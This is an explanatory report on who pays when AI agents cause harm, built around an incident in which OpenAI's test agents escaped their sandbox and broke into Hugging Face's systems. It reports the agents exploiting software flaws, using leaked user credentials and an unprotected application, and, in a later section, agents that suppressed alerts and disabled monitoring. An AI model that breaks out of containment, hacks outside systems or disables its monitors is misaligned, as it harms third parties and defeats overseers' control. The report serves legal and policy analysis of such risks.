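The monitoring would cost the developer $400,000 and save it $192,000, so the developer does not buy it. It would buy it only if s were above 0.5.

In this example, perfecting only one of the three parts of s would not lead the developer to buy the monitoring. The value of s would rise to 0.40 if victims could always identify the developer, to 0.48 if they always claimed, and to 0.30 if they always recovered the whole loss. If victims always identified the developer and always claimed, s would reach 0.80 and the developer would buy the monitoring.

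A Pigouvian tax could cover the missing 76% of the expected loss. But the government would have to know the probability of an accident to set the tax, and in June 2026 even OpenAI did not know it well.

The developer's decision also depends on its own estimate of the risk. If it wrongly believed that monitoring would cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, it would expect to prevent only $80,000 of losses, and would not spend $400,000 on monitoring even if it had to pay for all the damage.

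OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June even though the company would have to pay for any damage to its own network. This suggests that they misjudged the danger, regardless of who would pay for it. Liability would give a company a stronger reason to study the risk, but its estimate could still be wrong.

### Why a victim may not claim

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted compensation but preferred to avoid a legal fight, according to PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*, a Hungarian article that cites CNN. TechSpot reports that his public requests were instead for OpenAI to release complete records of its agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time.

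The $100 million was about equal to Hugging Face's annual revenue. At the prices implied by Forlini's estimate, it would buy 20 million to 75 million GPU hours, at least six times what OpenAI had used for its investigation by then. But the computing power was for the whole field, so it would not have repaid Hugging Face for its own work.

Delangue did want developers to be accountable. In an August interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he attributed the intrusion to engineers' mistakes and compared it to a leak from an unattended dishwasher. He also said that cyberattacks by agents must remain illegal, that the companies that create agents should answer for them, and that disclosure of such attacks should be mandatory. He seems to have wanted stronger rules for everyone more than a court case of his own.

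This is a reasonable position for a victim to take, because a lawsuit would cost Hugging Face legal fees and take up its engineers' time, while much of the benefit would go to future victims if OpenAI and its rivals became more careful. Shavell argued in *The Fundamental Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997) that someone deciding whether to sue has no financial reason to count the benefit to others. Too few victims may therefore sue, even when they would probably win.

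Hugging Face may have had other reasons too, though Delangue has not confirmed any of these. OpenAI was its customer, and the two companies were working together on the investigation. In a lawsuit, legal discovery could also have forced Hugging Face to hand over documents about its own security. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists discovery among the questions that the attack left unresolved. In September, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, whose major customers include OpenAI.

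Smaller victims have simpler reasons not to claim compensation. The museum lost $300 and a volunteer's time on a Saturday, and a lawyer would probably charge more than that to take the case. Others, like those Anthropic contacted in July, do not know they have anything to claim for until the developer tells them.

Parties other than the victim may also sue. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported in September that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California also sued OpenAI in November, and the company responded that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by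 its AI agents*).

Such cases can make a developer more careful even if the victim gets nothing. In the model, the developer's decision depends on what it expects to pay, so a fine paid to a state has the same effect as the same amount paid to Hugging Face in compensation. With a fine, however, Hugging Face would still have to cover its own costs.

### Care without payment

An accident can be expensive for a developer even if nobody claims. It has to investigate, and it may lose customers, staff or investors. If these private costs are O, the developer minimises:

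x + p(x)(O + sL)

In the example, sL is $2.4 million. Monitoring reduces the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, so it pays for itself if O + $2.4 million is more than $5 million. The developer would therefore buy monitoring if its own losses from an accident were more than $2.6 million. Even the lowest cost estimate for OpenAI's investigation is higher than that.

OpenAI's reputation was probably worth far more. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the intrusion to affect its share price when it goes public. If investors value the company at $1 trillion, a fall of 0.01% would cost its owners $100 million. So OpenAI already had a strong financial reason to prevent a well-publicised intrusion, but it failed to do so. It may have thought an intrusion was very unlikely, or not thought about one at all.

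The pauses that followed are also hard to explain by payments to victims, because nobody had forced OpenAI to pay any. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Anthropic told victims about intrusions they had not noticed, which made claims against it more likely, so it probably cared about more than minimising its legal bills.

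Reputation and staff concern about safety can evidently make a company more careful, but reputation works only when people hear about an incident. Google confirmed its case after a newspaper reported it. A developer that expects bad publicity from whatever it finds also has a reason not to look hard. Praise for openness helps offset this, and Forlini notes that many people praised OpenAI for its candour.

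Customers put even less pressure on a developer when the damage happens to another company. OpenAI emphasised that the intrusion had not affected its customers' data or its products, so those customers had less reason to leave. Amazon's shoppers could not check out during its outages, whereas someone using ChatGPT would not have noticed anything wrong while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

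Payments to victims therefore matter most for intrusions too small to make the news. An agent that damages a little-known wiki may do almost no harm to its developer's reputation. If the wiki's owner can't identify the developer or can't afford to make a claim, the developer also pays for almost none of the damage.

### Could the victim have prevented it more cheaply?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to treating one side as the sole cause of harm. He discussed cattle that stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. A rule that keeps the cattle out protects the farmer but harms the rancher, so Coase thought the question was which harm is worth avoiding.

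Restrictions on testing also have drawbacks. Without tests such as ExploitGym, the public might first learn how dangerous a model is when a criminal uses it. That is a good reason to run the tests but a weak reason to run them without monitoring, because monitoring is a much smaller burden than giving them up.

Coase also showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on the cheapest solution no matter who was legally liable. In the example, a potential victim would be willing to pay the developer $400,000 for monitoring that prevents $800,000 of expected losses. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had no reason to bargain beforehand, because Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running the tests and OpenAI did not know that its agents would choose Hugging Face. Coase stressed that bargaining is often too costly, and in that case it matters a great deal who is legally liable.

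In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. This might sometimes be a victim with a weak or exposed password. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and the application they took over on Modal required no password.

Each of those users could have replaced an exposed credential in minutes, for far less than it would have cost OpenAI to rebuild its test environment. Under Calabresi's test, the user is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for a single credential. But the 14 users are fewer than one in a million of Hugging Face's 18 million, and the agents might have needed only one of their credentials. Even if almost every user had been careful, the agents could still have found a way in. OpenAI could have protected all the users by containing its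 agents.

Besides the credentials, the agents needed to exploit flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets, which Hugging Face could have fixed but its users could not. The company might also have reacted sooner. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Lee explains that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to trigger a response. He recommends planting fake credentials and systems, which would give defenders a clear warning when an agent tries to use them.

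So users, Hugging Face and OpenAI could each have prevented part of the harm. OpenAI should probably pay for most of the damage, because only OpenAI knew that agents with reduced safeguards were trying to break into computers, and it could have stopped them at any time. But if victims were always fully compensated, they would have less reason to fix flaws in their own systems. Some legal systems therefore reduce compensation when the victim is partly at fault. In the example, a developer that was certain to face a claim and to pay 80% of the loss would still buy the monitoring.

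### Benefits to outsiders

The tests can also benefit other organisations that use Artifactory. The release notes for a new version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026), and organisations that install the update are safer. The size of this benefit depends on whether attackers would have found the flaws first, and nobody has published an estimate.

Security teams elsewhere also gained information they can use to prepare for similar attacks without suffering one first. Hugging Face and OpenAI described the attack in unusual detail, and hundreds of security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem.

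Hugging Face may even have benefited from the publicity. Forlini guesses that it helped attract Nvidia's offer of $12.93 billion, up from a valuation of $4.5 billion in 2023. That is possible, but Nvidia had been interested for years, and Delangue gave other reasons for the sale. The exact price, $12,930,300,000, doesn't help show how much the publicity mattered, because it is 100,000 times 129,303, the Unicode number for the hugging-face emoji.

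Pigou's argument also applies to benefits. A company that gets nothing for helping others will probably do too little of it. Pigou favoured subsidies in such cases, and a bug bounty works much like one. A developer that finds and reports serious flaws in widely used software arguably deserves some reward.

But it would be wrong to subtract all these benefits from Hugging Face's costs. The agents found the Artifactory flaws in OpenAI's own copy of the software. If monitoring had stopped them before they reached the internet, OpenAI could still have reported the flaws to JFrog, and the intrusion would not have happened. The agents found the flaws in Hugging Face's systems by attacking the company, but Hugging Face could have learned about them from a security test it had agreed to, with its own staff watching and without having to rebuild a third of its infrastructure.

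## What existing law makes AI companies pay for

The monitoring example assumed that every claim succeeds. Courts reject some claims, which lowers s, the share of the loss that a developer expects to pay. Even if victims always identified the developer, always brought a claim, and recovered 80% of their losses when they won, the developer would buy the monitoring only if more than 62.5% of claims succeeded (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

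Nobody can estimate that percentage reliably, because no court has yet decided whether a company must pay when its agent breaks into another company's servers. The requirements for each kind of claim are better known. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but its situation shows where such a claim would be strong and where it might fail.

### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect government and financial computers, and later extended it to almost any computer on the internet. It is mainly a criminal law, but section 1030(g) also lets victims sue. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, contains four offences that might fit an intrusion by an agent:

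| Clause | What the offender must do | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in some cases, such as access for commercial gain |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program or command | Intentional | 10 years, or more if it causes serious injury or death |
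| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None needed, but there must be damage and loss | 1 year |

To sue, Hugging Face would have to prove one of these offences and one of five kinds of harm. The easiest harm for a company to prove is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the systems, so rebuilding a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure would easily qualify. The museum's $300 bill and eight hours of a volunteer's time at $40 an hour come to $620, about an eighth of the threshold.

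The other four kinds of harm are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Damage to ten or more computers can increase a criminal sentence but does not by itself allow a civil claim, so the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's harmful package would probably have to show $5,000 in losses too.

A victim must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage. The discovery date matters because some of Anthropic's victims heard nothing for months. If financial loss is the only qualifying harm, the victim can recover only economic damages.

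Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. Hugging Face therefore could not sue OpenAI under the CFAA only for building an insecure sandbox or training a model that behaved badly. It would have to show that OpenAI committed one of the offences by running the tests. The exclusion applies only to CFAA claims, so Hugging Face could still bring a negligence claim under state law.

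### Reckless testing and unintended access

In early August, three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr argued in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that a company may be reckless under clause (a)(5)(B) if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July somewhat strengthens this argument.

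However, the recklessness in that clause concerns the damage, and the offender must still have accessed the computer intentionally. A victim who could prove intentional access would not need to prove recklessness, because clause (a)(5)(C) requires only damage and loss. Proving recklessness could let a prosecutor seek five years in prison instead of one, but it adds little to a claim for compensation.

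Cohen and colleagues also cite two precedents. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the internet worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access the computers, even though he had not intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage that Porsche had not intended. The ruling came early in the case, and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

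These cases show that a company can be liable for unwanted damage by a program that nobody was steering at the time. They are less helpful on unintended access, because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant its update to reach its customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay in the sandbox, and Anthropic told Claude to break into a company that was meant to be fictional.

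Another law firm, Alston & Bird, was more doubtful that prosecutors could prove intent. Its *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that someone who orders an agent to hack is as guilty as someone who hacks with any other tool. The case is harder if the instruction was vague, and a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable. Intent is hardest to prove when the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, unless they had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

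A court can also treat deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's handling of the June alert looks more like a misjudgement than a deliberate effort not to know, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network.

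A CFAA claim by Hugging Face would probably fail on intent without evidence, such as internal messages, that somebody expected the agents to attack outsiders.

### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

A company usually owes a duty to people its own activity foreseeably endangers. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and the letter from the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other attorneys general cites press reports of more. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations at once. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

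The meaning of reasonable care is less clear. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The developer in the monitoring example would be negligent under this test, because a court counts the victim's losses in full. But the court, like a government setting a Pigouvian tax, needs some idea of how likely the accident was.

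Courts therefore also look at what other careful companies do, which is difficult when an industry has few settled practices. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, meaning liable however careful the makers were. Victims would then have to show that a company failed in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

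A company cannot always excuse itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them. Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet is a simple and familiar precaution, so the victims of Irregular's tests have a fairly strong argument that reasonable care was not taken. Hugging Face's case is more complicated because OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face would probably focus on the monitors that OpenAI was not running and its decision to resume testing.

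Victims rarely have the developer's records, but Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a claim can succeed without them. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself without examining the software. Similarly, if a developer's agents end up inside another company's servers during a test, a court might infer that the test was not run properly.

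The stricter rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted may help future victims more than Hugging Face. US courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But publicity makes the risk harder to deny. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, predicts that the next company in OpenAI's position will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

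The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than proving carelessness. Negligence law generally does not compensate financial losses that involve no physical injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The court worried that such claims would have no clear limit.

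Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but the servers still worked, and courts have disagreed about whether altering data counts as property damage. A company that paid investigators and learned that an agent had only viewed its systems would have a weaker claim. The users who spent ten minutes replacing their access tokens would probably recover nothing.

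OpenAI could also argue that the Modal customer whose unprotected application its agents used shares the blame. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* traces that weakness to the customer's settings. A court could assign part of the fault to that customer and part to Hugging Face for the flaws in its software. In California, a victim's share of the fault reduces the compensation but does not eliminate it.

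Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about existing law. He told a Senate subcommittee that state tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, is flexible enough for new technology (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He thought the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind. But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he presumably does not think negligence law is enough.

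### Crawlers and trespass

The museum's problem was an agent that requested public pages too often, and the CFAA is unlikely to help with that, even if the museum's losses reach $5,000. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that collecting data from pages open to everyone is not access "without authorization", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026).

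Trespass to chattels fits better. It is an old claim for intentional interference with someone's belongings, and US courts have extended it to computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court ordered a price-comparison site to stop crawling eBay. The crawler sent less than 2% of the requests eBay's site received, but the court feared that others would start crawling the site too.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court narrowed the trespass claim by requiring damage to the computers or impairment of their operation. The court found no trespass by a former Intel employee who had sent mass emails to the company's staff, because the emails did neither.

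The museum could satisfy this test because its website went down. It would have to prove only that the travel company intended its agent to use the site, not that the company wanted to cause the outage. An owner whose website stayed up but who paid a slightly larger bandwidth bill would have a harder time. If crawlers from twenty companies together overloaded a server that any one of them would barely affect, the owner would have to show what each company contributed. Wikimedia would first have to prove whose agents helped cause the Wikidata outage.

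### Amazon v. Perplexity

Other agents log in with a customer's permission even though the website has banned them. Before 2026, the leading case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that gathered people's social media accounts on one page. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a website may revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. A company that continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA.

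Amazon made a similar argument against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. Perplexity continued to let the Assistant shop there and didn't label its visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from the store.

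The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works:

1. A user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded for the court that the user accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Smith reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking the law, its users might be guilty of helping it.

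The court thought Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* therefore still matters for a company that logs in to a website itself. A court might reach a different result for an agent that runs on its developer's servers than for one that runs in the user's browser, even if the shopper cannot tell them apart.

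Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling is narrow, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and whether other evidence might show that it controlled the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. He also noted that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service.

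Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

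The digital rights group EFF welcomed the August ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make useful tools. The law professor Eric Goldman was more ambivalent in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If websites turn to contracts, ordinary people could unknowingly break the terms of sites they visit. But websites need some power to refuse hostile visitors, though Goldman expects them to claim too much of it.

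The ruling could disadvantage third parties by shifting responsibility from developers to users. If a court applied the same reasoning to Andrew, whose agent removed somebody from a gym's waiting list, he would be the person who accessed the booking system. He could not have redesigned the agent, and he has less money than its developer to pay for any harm.

The reasoning is less helpful to OpenAI. Its tests involved no outside user, and the agents ran on its own systems. If an agent is only a tool, the party that used it to enter Hugging Face would most obviously be OpenAI. Hugging Face would still have to prove intent.

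### California, Britain and the European Union

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot avoid civil liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law firm Alston & Bird regards it as a sign that lawmakers want responsibility to stay with people and organisations.

California's AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. OpenAI could no longer defend a negligence suit there by arguing that its agents attacked Hugging Face autonomously. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the attack was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 does not change the CFAA's intent requirement, because a state cannot amend federal law.

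Intent is also an obstacle under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. The Act does have an offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but the offender must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. A developer that wrongly believed its agents were confined to a sandbox would probably lack that knowledge. The victim could still sue for negligence, although English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss.

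The European Union has gone further, but mainly for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

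A business like Hugging Face cannot claim compensation under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes even part of the time. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but a freelance photographer who lost a client's pictures would not.

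Even Hugging Face's individual users would have gained little if the Directive had applied in July. It covers destroyed or corrupted data, but the agents mostly copied data. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI could make that argument about its unreleased research model, so the Directive is poorly suited to accidents during testing. Businesses must rely on the general liability law of each member state.

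### Government action and lawsuits so far

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. It tells the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally (quoted in Cohen and colleagues). As Alston & Bird point out, the order does not extend the CFAA or create new claims. It may lead prosecutors to investigate more cases, but they must still prove intent.

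State officials have relied more on consumer protection law. On 3 August, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including staff complaints about safeguards and anything related to earlier intrusions. They warned that courts could penalise it for failing to do so. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests of this kind until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

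Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena, an order to hand over documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Before the intrusion, several states had begun a separate investigation into user data, children's safety and advertising, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

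The public interest group then sued in a California state court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Constantin quotes the group's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group may have difficulty showing that it has the right to sue, because the agents did not enter its own computers.

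California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not face that difficulty because the state can sue on the public's behalf. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and of being a public nuisance, which in law means unreasonably interfering with rights that everyone shares. Bonta wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the risky ones.

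Neither theory requires proof that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. To prove deception, Bonta has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people. His complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

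The nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance law to opioid marketing. Bonta would probably have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger to the public, and the warnings in May and June would be important evidence. Calculating the profits would also be difficult, because an internal test earns no revenue directly.

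No settlement or judgment has been announced in either lawsuit. Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to bring its own claim under the CFAA.

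## Proposals for stricter liability and compulsory insurance

Under existing law, Hugging Face would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion, and a negligence claim might fail because its losses were mostly financial. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, suggested the simpler rule that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His own bill would not go that far, but some other proposals would. The proposals differ mainly in how badly a company must behave before it has to pay.

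### One accident under three rules

The developer in the monitoring example could spend $400,000 to cut the chance of a $10 million intrusion from 10% to 2%. Suppose it does so and takes every other reasonable precaution, but one of its agents still gets out and damages another company's network.

Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it took reasonable care, and the victim bears the $10 million loss. A recklessness rule gives the same result, since the developer did not ignore a known danger. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the loss no matter how careful it was.

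| What the developer did | Negligence | Recklessness | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the monitoring | Victim bears the loss | Victim bears the loss | Developer pays |
| Skipped it without realising the danger | Developer pays | Victim bears the loss | Developer pays |
| Skipped it despite clear warnings | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |

If courts judge care accurately, both negligence and strict liability give the developer enough reason to buy the monitoring. But Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that they have different effects on how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose a round of tests is worth $500,000 to the developer:

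Developer's gain after paying for monitoring: $500,000 − $400,000 = $100,000

Remaining expected loss to outsiders: 2% × $10 million = $200,000

Under negligence, the developer would run the tests, because it gains $100,000 and owes nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $100,000, so it would cancel the tests or look for a safer way to run them. The difference matters for rapid iteration because a company that tests twice as often creates about twice the risk, even if it runs each test carefully.

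### The bills

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. It would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law, and has separate tests for operators, who run agents, and developers, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
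- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Murphy said executives might go to prison, which would give them a personal reason to be careful but would not pay for a victim's repairs.

Before the announcement, Hawley had described the bill as punishing reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, Roll Call reported. The bill's standard for developers looks easier to prove than recklessness, because "should have known" usually describes negligence. The developer that bought the monitoring would probably owe nothing under this bill.

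Hugging Face would have a much better claim than it has now. It would not need to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion, and OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The argument would be about safeguards, and OpenAI had not been running its monitors on those tests. However, the CFAA currently bars claims for negligent software design, and the developer provision would not help victims much unless the sponsors overrode that bar. The museum's $620 loss would also remain too small for a claim unless they lowered the $5,000 threshold.

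Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 7 October with the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The developer would therefore pay in every row of the table.

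Neither proposal had become law by early December. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the CLAIM Act a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Reports disagree on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to.

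Two earlier federal proposals would treat AI more like a manufactured product. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, partly to discourage companies from "rushing AI systems to market" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Under the bill, a court could infer that a design was defective from the kind of accident it caused, without proof of a specific defect (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). A claim about the July intrusion would therefore not fail just because the intrusion happened before the bill became law.

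The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would let victims sue developers for negligence or under strict liability. According to Mondaq, the draft covers financial harm, which would remove one of Hugging Face's biggest obstacles under negligence law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. It would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The bill covers development and training as well as release, so a developer would be liable even if the model was still being tested. The intrusion into Hugging Face was almost certainly too small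 to count as a catastrophe under the bill.

| Proposal | When a developer would pay | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Its safeguards were unreasonable and it should have known the agent could hack | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Its product was defective, lacked a proper warning or broke a warranty | Introduced in 2025 |
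| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Negligence, strict liability or a broken warranty | Draft, March 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Its model caused a catastrophe, regardless of fault | Model bill for states, July 2026 |

### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration also wants AI companies to pay for harm, but it prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control (Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

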